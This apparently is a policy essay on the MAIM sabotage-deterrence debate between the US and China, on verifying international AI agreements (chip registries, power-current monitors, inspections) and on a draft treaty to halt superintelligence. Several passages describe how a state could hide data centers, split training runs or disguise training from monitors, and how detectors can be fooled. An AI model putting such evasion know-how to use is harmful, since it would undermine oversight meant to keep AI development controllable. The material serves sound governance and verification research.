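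Governments have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to the campaign against Iran. But none of these targets could have destroyed the United States in retaliation, and North Korea built its weapons anyway.

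The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would instead strike a rival's AI project before it was finished, to keep it from succeeding.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. There is a clear red line, everyone can see an attack coming, and the culprit is obvious. The victim's weapons survive a first strike, and its retaliation almost certainly succeeds. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They conclude that MAIM lacks the red line, the visibility, the obvious culprit and the shared understanding, and they doubt the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these standards apply to retaliation, while MAIM is meant to work by prevention. They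 argue that sabotaging a training run sets a project back whether or not anyone knows who did it, and that the saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is right that sabotage can work anonymously, but it also proposes using the early steps of its escalation ladder to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that mistakes sabotage for a software fault won't recognize the warning. To make the warning clear, the saboteur has to reveal who it is, and then it risks the retaliation that anonymity would have helped it avoid.

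### Staying vulnerable on purpose

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. Their recommendations are meant to make these threats more predictable. Governments would tell each other how they would escalate and which national security interests they would act to protect. They would keep discussing red lines as the technology changed and gradually replace some spying with agreed monitoring. They would also avoid hardening AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

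IAPS lists some policies the United States would adopt if it wanted MAIM to work. It would build data centers in remote places, away from other critical infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to war. It would also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could keep watching and would have a milder option than missiles. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, advised locking down the labs.

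*Against racing to AGI* (2025) offers a good reason for this advice. It warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on ballistic attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A reader defending the proposal in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data center. This might be one of the better red lines available, because outsiders can see excavation more easily than an algorithm.

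Deterrence is one of three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*. The others are nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities from spreading, especially to terrorists, and competitiveness, which means not falling behind other states. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls MAIM the linchpin of the whole strategy.

Competitiveness supports deterrence fairly well, because two countries that stay nearly level have less to fear from each other. Nonproliferation is harder to reconcile with deterrence. A lab that Chinese intelligence can enter is probably easier for other thieves to enter. If the United States withholds chips from China as part of nonproliferation, it slows Chinese developers but widens the gap that would give China a reason to attack.

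### What a rival can see

Deterrence requires each side to notice when the other crosses the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder to do reliably than the proposal assumes. Satellite images can reveal a large data center, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites, and that even if a project were not hidden, a foreign government might be unsure how dangerous its systems were.

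The problem looks even worse in MIRI's account. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. They can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training, through further training or software that lets it act as an agent. A foreign intelligence service has to track these capabilities from a distance, partly by interpreting the opinions of engineers who are themselves unsure.

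Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that security at most labs is remarkably lax. A spy inside a lab might well learn that AI systems had taken over the research, even if nobody knew how capable the next model would be. But spies can learn this only while labs are easy to infiltrate. A government that came to see AI as decisive would be under pressure to secure its labs, and its rivals would then lose sight of the project when they most needed to see it.

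### One red line too late and one too early

Hendrycks proposes drawing the red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. MIRI considers this about as late as a state could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put superintelligence months to years after full automation, whereas Abecassis had raised the possibility of days to weeks.

Suppose China needs six weeks to notice that an American lab has automated its research, and another four to confirm it and decide what to do. Suppose also that China needs four weeks to learn whether each act of sabotage has worked. If superintelligence is a year away when the lab automates its research, China has 42 weeks left after its decision, enough for ten attempts. It can start gently and escalate only if the Americans continue. If superintelligence is 16 weeks away, China has six weeks left and time for only one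 attempt, so it has a strong reason to begin with its most destructive option. If superintelligence is eight weeks away, it arrives two weeks before China has decided what to do.

In the 16-week case, China can still respond but has no time to escalate gradually. Gradual escalation is supposed to keep MAIM from turning into war, and it requires a response window several times longer than a single response takes. A late red line could therefore be dangerous even if it left China more than enough time for one response.

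Now suppose China draws the line much earlier and says it will sabotage any American data center that uses more than one gigawatt of power. China can check this by satellite and would have years to react. But suppose American companies have three such centers under construction, mostly for paying customers. If China attacks, it starts a conflict over projects that may threaten nobody. If it does nothing, American officials learn that its threats are empty. The United States also has less reason to hold back from automated research, because China already treats it as an offender. The line might not even prevent automated research, since better algorithms could one day make it possible in a smaller data center.

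The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines for similar reasons. One warned that setting them too early could hold back beneficial work. Another said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. A power limit, for example, is easy to check but does not measure the risk itself.

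A state can also approach a line in steps too small to justify an attack, a method that strategists call salami slicing. AI systems might do 60 percent of a lab's research this spring, 70 percent by autumn and 80 percent a year from now. A rival that did not go to war at 70 percent will find it hard to justify doing so at 80 percent. Wildeford and Delaney consider this a serious weakness, as does MIRI.

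Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows where that threshold is, but no rival has tested it by taking down the power grid. Laws also work with vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to deter anyone, but they think continuing talks could make a vague threshold more precise over time.

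The power grid example is weaker than it looks, because the ambiguity is mostly about how the United States would respond. Everyone would know that the grid had gone down. The same is true of Taiwan, where American policy leaves the response open but a Chinese invasion would be unmistakable. With AI research, the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened. IAPS offers a closer comparison in Russian flights near NATO territory, where nobody has defined what a jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, and Russia still holds back. But these flights happen repeatedly and both sides learn from each incident, while an intelligence explosion might not give them many chances to learn.

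MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, and accept that this delays some benefits of AI. The gigawatt example shows why one country could not easily impose such a line by threat alone. Most of the difficulties in the example would disappear if both countries had agreed on the line and were still below it, but that arrangement would be close to a treaty.

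### Would the threat work?

In a critique published soon after the proposal appeared, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be a much smaller task, because the most advanced projects depend on a few enormous data centers and the supply chain for the best AI hardware is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

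Each side could be right about a different goal, since destroying a country's whole AI industry might take hundreds of attacks, while disrupting its most advanced project for a few months might take a handful. MIRI doubts that even the most sophisticated sabotage would do more than slow a project down. It notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and the most famous case of successful cyber sabotage, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Developers can also restore a copy of a model saved before an attack.

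A delay could still be enough to deny a rival a decisive advantage. Suppose the United States leads China by six months and Chinese sabotage delays American labs by six months. The American project survives but loses its lead. But if the United States then delays Chinese labs by six months too, it regains that lead, and both countries have lost half a year. Abecassis reports something similar from tabletop exercises that simulate an AI race. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a session in which spying, cyberattacks or even strikes halted AI development.

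A state also has to be willing to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Fear of nuclear retaliation could therefore discourage cyber sabotage as well as missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as proof that vague red lines deter. If it can deter attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centers.

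Abecassis also questions whether governments will see the danger in time, as do Wildeford and Delaney. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, and that Chinese analysts are surely as alert as American ones. This supports the claim that both countries will have options ready, but it is much weaker evidence that a president or a party leader would use them against a country with nuclear weapons because of a forecast about software. IAPS observes that a larger number of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as the stakes become clear, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

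Oscar Delaney quantifies these doubts in his review of the debate for IAPS. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

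The figures are one researcher's judgment, and the second step counts only cases in which China attacks. If the United States never raced because it expected sabotage, there would be no attacks, and MAIM would have worked better than in any case he counted. Delaney recognizes that the United States might hold back for this reason, or at least race less visibly. If one accepts the rest of his numbers, 25 percent is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the threat would slow AI.

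### What a state keeps by stopping

Rehman and his colleagues raised a problem that better spying and weapons would not fix. A state that gives up its superintelligence project loses about as much as it would if it went ahead and a rival sabotaged the project, since it ends up without the project either way, so it might as well try.

This is correct if stopping leaves the state with nothing. Suppose a government values success at 100, a sabotaged attempt at minus 10 and stopping at 0. It will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is at least 91 percent likely to succeed, and hardly any military operation is that reliable. But if the red line still allows medicine, scientific research and profitable AI services, stopping might be worth 50, and the government will stop if it thinks sabotage is at least 46 percent likely to succeed. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much deterrence depends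 on what rivals allow below the line. If China also sabotaged ordinary American AI companies, it would remove most of the reward for staying below the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja give a similar answer to the RAND objection. They would tie the threat to especially dangerous methods, such as fully automated research, to give even a determined rival a reason to choose safer ones. A rival that persisted would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and would show other states that its intentions were hostile. They do not believe that a state expecting this response would pursue dominance at any cost.

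Stopping is also worth less if the other side doesn't stop, because a government that holds back while its rival keeps building can expect to lose its position anyway. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained the power to. They point out that Hendrycks and Khoja declare such trust impossible without considering whether a state could deliberately earn it.

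Such a promise has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's deal, since a country with overwhelming power would have little to fear from breaking it. Patell and Guest add that the leaders who make a promise may change their minds or leave office before it matters. They think it is very hard to promise restraint credibly if China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage.

China is unlikely to be certain, though. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States gets there first, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would then use it to subjugate China. Together, these put the chance of subjugation at 12.5 percent. American measures that halved the third probability would reduce the danger to about 6 percent, which might be enough to keep China from attacking. But such reassurance reduces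 the risk of war without slowing AI down. If China no longer felt threatened enough to sabotage American projects, American labs would have one less reason to pause for alignment work.

### Does MAIM make war more likely?

The RAND critique's most serious charge was that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each country would watch the other with near-paranoia for a moment that neither could define, and either might attack because of a mistake. The danger would increase as a country neared superintelligence, because if it got there before its rival struck, it could prevent the strike.

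Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems. They argue that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if MAIM had never been proposed, and that escalation ladders, talks and monitoring should make mistakes rarer. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive, because they see sabotage as self-defense against an aggressive bid for total dominance.

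The reply is a good one if states would attack anyway, but otherwise a doctrine that makes sabotage seem legitimate could create a new danger. Mazarr says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts view the competition as gradual and see no moment of decisive disadvantage approaching. Estimates of the risk of preventive war vary greatly. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a 2025 RAND working paper led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Hendrycks and Khoja think a third country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

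*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American-Chinese race as a series of games. In the simplest, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both countries choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring them the most growth. Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, hope the threat of sabotage will make actual attacks unnecessary. Competition and instability grow worse when Root adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes. Cooperation becomes more favorable when he adds risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. So the fear of losing control, which is half of the original dilemma, may do more for stability than the fear of being dominated.

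*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why nuclear deterrence may not carry over to AI. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it fails, and I the fixed loss from striking, whether or not it succeeds. Striking first is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π. With π at 0.5, D at 100 and I at 10, the threshold is 120. Raising D to 1,000 raises it to 1,020, so greater damage from a failed strike makes striking first less attractive.

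In the paper's AI race, D drops out of the threshold because a country that waits does not reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. A worse expected catastrophe therefore does not make it more willing to wait. MAIM can be understood as an attempt to restore the missing penalty by sabotaging only a country that goes ahead. But losing some data centers is a small penalty compared with nuclear war, and the prize for going ahead may be just as large.

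Two of the RAND critics have since proposed protecting AI projects from attack rather than keeping them mutually vulnerable. In 2026 Mazarr suggested that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that no first strike could succeed. He argues that this is closer to what prevented nuclear war, because Cold War stability came from forces that could survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the AI industry more resilient, in part to avoid disrupting American technological progress.

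Hardening is reassuring only if superintelligence arrives slowly. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and to take years to yield real military advantages. In that case no single project is worth a war, and protecting all of them eases tensions. But if a few months of automated research could produce a decisive advantage, a rival would see a hardened data center as preparation for its defeat. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold would change his analysis.

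His plan also wouldn't give alignment researchers more time. He includes alignment in his broader resilience program, but nothing in the plan would slow either country down. MAIM carries a greater risk of war, but it might delay them.

### How long deterrence could last

Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can hold off destabilizing superintelligence projects "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement whose stability they can verify. The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, only spies and saboteurs that the rival knows about. More stable versions include verification and enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja mention possible measures such as chip location checks and AI-assisted data center inspections.

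During the delay, developers could keep using and studying systems up to the red line, which would give alignment researchers advanced models to experiment on. But a cyberattack that shut down a data center for three months would also stop any safety work running there, and labs that expected such attacks might rush to finish their most important training first. The delay would therefore be much more useful for alignment research if the threat never had to be carried out.

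Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a natural route to an agreement. States rarely accept inspections without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage could give them one. It could also enforce the agreement, which matters because wary rivals would not agree to stop unless they could detect and prevent violations.

MIRI objects that this reasoning is circular. The threat is supposed to win access for inspectors, but it is believable only if the state making it can monitor its red line, which requires inspectors. MIRI thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening something other than dangerous AI projects, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI. It considers this close to blackmail and warns that anything a state revealed under such pressure would need the closest scrutiny.

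The circular dependence is probably weaker than MIRI suggests. Espionage already gives states some information, and a rough suspicion can be enough to request a limited inspection, which makes the next threat or request more precise. Cold War arms control also began with what each side could see from its own satellites. But this process takes time, and it has to advance faster than AI does. According to IAPS, whether a MAIM regime could last for years or even decades depends crucially on verification, as it would for a treaty. The early period, when states can make threats but have few means of checking, would be the most dangerous, and Hendrycks and Khoja don't estimate how long it would last.

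## How an AI agreement could be verified

Aschenbrenner's objection to an early treaty and the case for MAIM both depend on how much one country can learn about another's AI projects, and how soon. Without an agreement, a government has only satellites, spies and public information. With one, it could also count the other country's chips, attach instruments to them and question its engineers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. But they think a cheater could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

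Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the same data center did no other work in secret, and that no large data center went undeclared. A country that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so even excellent monitoring of known data centers does little good if the country can hide a large one.

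### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Chips are the easiest part of an AI project to count because very few companies can make advanced ones. Electricity has too many other uses, and an algorithm takes up almost no space. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and track it to its data center. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a registry of chip owners and locations could be ready in under a year.

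The simplest way to check a registry is to send inspectors. Each country declares its AI data centers, and inspectors confirm that a random sample of the chips is there and install cameras to make sure no chips are removed. This would work today, but it would put foreign inspectors inside some of each country's most sensitive buildings.

A chip could instead report its approximate location by exchanging signals with servers in known places and timing the replies. The chip would sign its messages with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could fake the location. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could resist a capable government, and they expected more secure chips to take at least two years. A sealed device added to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

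The main weakness of chip accounting is the stock of chips made before an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but the buildings it had identified held only 15 percent of the total. Sales records and informants could account for many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might stay missing.

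Satellites would find the largest hidden sites. A data center with 10,000 H100s (Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit) draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One automated search of satellite images recognized every data center above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like a supermarket's. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government actively hiding its data centers could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

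### How long a hidden data center would need

Whether a hidden data center matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Several proposals limit the total operations in a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits from 10²⁴ operations, in a draft treaty to halt superintelligence, to 10²⁷, in two other proposals.

If an H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 percent of this, one chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁴ operations then takes about 29,000 chip-days, for example 1,000 chips for 29 days. A further assumption is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's amount each year.

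| Training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |
| Same ability as 10²⁷, two years later | 9 years | 11 months | 32 days |
| Same ability as 10²⁷, four years later | 12 months | 36 days | 4 days |

With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a secret data center of 10,000 chips would at first be of little use to a cheater, because the forbidden training run would take eight years. Four years later, the same data center could train a model of the same ability in 36 days. The parties could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites. With a limit of 10²⁴, a cheater would need only 1,000 chips and a month from the start. Satellites would hardly help to find a site that small, so the agreement would depend on having counted nearly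 all the chips. Faster chips would shorten all the times in the table.

A cheater might also split one run among many small sites, which is a reason to track chips instead of buildings. Scher and Thiergart suggest that even data centers with around 5,000 chips may need monitoring for this reason.

### Checking what a data center runs

Inspectors who know where the chips are also have to learn what they are doing. A developer could declare every job it ran and how much chip time each one took. Inspectors would check a sample and then see whether enough unexplained time remained for a forbidden run. Ten thousand chips provide 300,000 chip-days in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only 29,000. To rule one out, inspectors have to account for more than 90 percent of the chips' time, or about 99 percent in a data center with 100,000 chips.

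The least intrusive instruments measure electricity without accessing the developer's data or code. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded its current during permitted work. A program that had learned only this pattern flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recorded stretches of forbidden training, even when the training was disguised. When the program monitored the chip continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. Kimpson reports that earlier detectors, which had learned from examples of training, caught as little as 43 percent when the disguise was new to them.

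This result is promising, but the test was small. The AI model was tiny by current standards, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the detector. The method also depends on a clean recording of permitted work. When Kimpson contaminated that recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real data center. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. Because a large training run uses many chips at once, inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms and look for simultaneous alarms from thousands of chips. Kimpson's experiment used only one chip, so it couldn't test this.

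A more intrusive method is to copy some of the data that passes between chips and rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a version that technicians could add quickly to existing data centers. Each side would repeat the work on computers it trusts, and the two would compare results. This method gives much better evidence than a power reading, but the equipment handles the developer's secrets. According to Baker and colleagues, recording all the traffic between chips would also require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

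AI chips could keep signed records of the code and data they used. Baker and colleagues consider this potentially the most precise method and the hardest to secure. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and designers can't repair most hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

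Inspectors might not need to identify what the chips are computing if they could make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips and restricting the connections between groups. Each group could still process customers' questions, which takes little communication with other groups, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment and no access to the developer's code. If every method left inspectors in doubt, they could require the operator to switch off the chips and then check that the chips stayed off.

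Most of these methods aim to detect forbidden training, so they could miss automated research. A power sensor, for example, could give much the same readings whether AI systems were doing research or serving customers. Inspectors would need to know what the model was working on to tell the two apart, so a ban on automated research requires more intrusive checks than a limit on the size of training runs.

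### Checking what researchers are doing

Research is harder to monitor than computing because a better algorithm may come from a few people and some small experiments. Baker and colleagues describe methods that apply to projects with thousands of chips, and do not claim that these would catch much smaller violations. But if efficiency gains drive the figures in the table above, an agreement that ignores small-scale research will have to keep tightening its other limits. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is meant to address this by making research transparent.

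The other source of evidence is people. An agreement could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, pay them for reporting violations, and show them some of their employer's declarations so they could spot false ones. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts. Neither method needs new technology, and intelligence agencies could supplement both without the other country's permission. Inspectors would have to keep their questions narrow, because engineers who know enough to expose a violation could also reveal trade secrets.

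OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Keeping that many people quiet would be difficult, but a government could use a much smaller group of loyal staff and watch them closely. The number of people involved is also likely to fall as AI takes over more of the research. Baker and colleagues expect some witnesses to remain, including managers and the workers who build and maintain data centers. They also suggest training AI systems that do research to refuse to help with violations and to report them, although a determined cheater could remove that training.

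### The conflict between openness and security

Many of these checks would reveal more than whether a country is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep to the deal.

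If one leaves out discounting and the cost of the attempt, cheating does not pay when

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for keeping the deal, which the cheater loses if the other side finds out, and G is the gain from success. Suppose S is 10 and G is 40. If p is 10 percent, inspectors need to detect at least 33 percent of efforts that have not yet succeeded. If faster technological progress raises p to 20 percent, they need to detect at least 75 percent.

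If the inspected country can safely allow only inspections that would detect up to 50 percent, a deal is possible in the slower case but not in the faster one, even though both countries would prefer a deal to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond whether a country was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is a serious challenge to Aschenbrenner, who argued that a deal would be unstable because the temptation to cheat would be so great. But their proof assumes that inspectors with enough access can make detection nearly certain, and no existing method makes it nearly certain for AI.

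Iraq is their clearest example of the conflict. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s could be verified without intrusive inspections because spies could see a battleship under construction from outside the shipyard. The same governments failed to limit military aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making them and Britain did not want inspectors to discover how poorly prepared it was. AI data centers also have both civilian and military uses, so they are closer to the aircraft case. Gan's model includes the resources used for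 monitoring but not the risk that inspections would expose military weaknesses.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1980s. The Americans proposed inspecting missile sites anywhere and at any time, until they realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. American negotiators had devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

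Two countries might use software to verify an AI agreement. Both would examine a test program in advance, run it on a secure machine that holds the developer's model, and receive only a result such as pass or fail. The national security publication Lawfare explains that engineers can write the program to keep only the information the test requires, while a human inspector may remember anything. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted this approach for confidential safety tests. But all three wanted the pilot to work, and Baker and colleagues expect that a capable government could break the security features of current chips, which could expose the model or falsify the result.

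A registry of data centers creates a different danger, because it could also be used to choose targets. This matters if either government is considering the sabotage that MAIM relies on. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, but both expected those forces to survive an attack, and a data center might not.

Washington and Beijing might also disagree about how much inspection they need. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States favored inspections during the Cold War partly because Moscow could already learn a great deal from America's open society. China may similarly think that inspections would now reveal more to the United States than to China.

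### What carries over from nuclear inspection

Many routine nuclear inspection methods would work for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares countries' declarations with what its inspectors find, uses cameras that reveal tampering, and checks buildings for hidden rooms during construction. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the agency's methods might apply to AI. The agency also relies on national intelligence services, which have often discovered violations before it did, and an AI inspectorate would probably need the same help.

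Chip factories are about as good a starting point for verification as enrichment plants, because they are few, large and hard to build in secret. But once a chip leaves the factory, it is much harder to find than nuclear material, because it gives off no radiation and looks like any other computer part from a distance. A data center can also switch from permitted to forbidden work within seconds, and someone can copy a finished model onto a disk.

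The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two thirds every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely stayed the same since 1997, according to Uppsala University (2026), while AI abilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. Inspectors would also be hard to hire, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

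### Trials and untested parts

In July 2026, researchers at leading AI companies wrote in a public letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Engineers have begun to build some of these tools. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes a pilot that is connecting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200s and rerunning declared work to check it.

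The startup Lucid Computing is preparing a test that may be harder. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, it describes installing its equipment in a working cluster at a government-funded research institute. The institute will try to defeat the equipment using a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance. Amodo says the results will become public even if they are bad for Lucid.

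Other parts exist only as designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all traffic into and out of a cluster without requiring the two countries to trust the same chip. A small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Proving which version of a model is running seems closer to practical use. Participants in *AViD Workshop 2026* judged that current methods could do it, and companies have their own reason to want it, since it would help protect against tampering.

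*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. That seems plausible for known data centers, where several independent methods can support one another and the chips can be switched off as a last resort. It is much less certain for hidden data centers. The published trials involve at most a few racks of chips, and none has shown that a complete system works across a large data center or can withstand a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

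No one has tested how quickly two governments would act on a warning. Officials could take weeks to respond, even though a sensor may react in three seconds. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate further or demand a temporary pause of the suspected cluster. An automatic pause would be especially valuable because a country accused of cheating could not finish its training run during the dispute. The pause would have to cause little enough disruption for an innocent developer to accept it after a false alarm.

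## A proposed treaty to halt superintelligence development

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four researchers at MIRI present a full draft of a treaty that would test these methods (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under its 15 articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable general AI. MIRI, which published the draft in November 2025, thinks the halt could last decades. A shorter version by Scher and colleagues appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

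In October 2025, a month before the draft treaty came out, a public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to Scher and colleagues. The draft adds the limits, inspectors and penalties that a prohibition would need.

The four researchers believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, which the researchers consider far too high.

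### Why a halt by one or two countries would be short

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the present frontier. It is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take, so the pauses might delay it by more than these estimates.

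The second estimate is especially uncertain. Developers in a third country would have trouble buying chips if the United States and China stopped selling them, so they could take much longer to catch up. But the halt would also put many skilled engineers out of work, and MIRI warns that even a few of them moving to a country outside the agreement would greatly help AI projects there.

### Limits on training and chips

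The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that monitors chips and updates the limits. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could add members.

The main limits apply to the total number of operations in a training run.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
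| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed, on monitored chips if the cluster is large |

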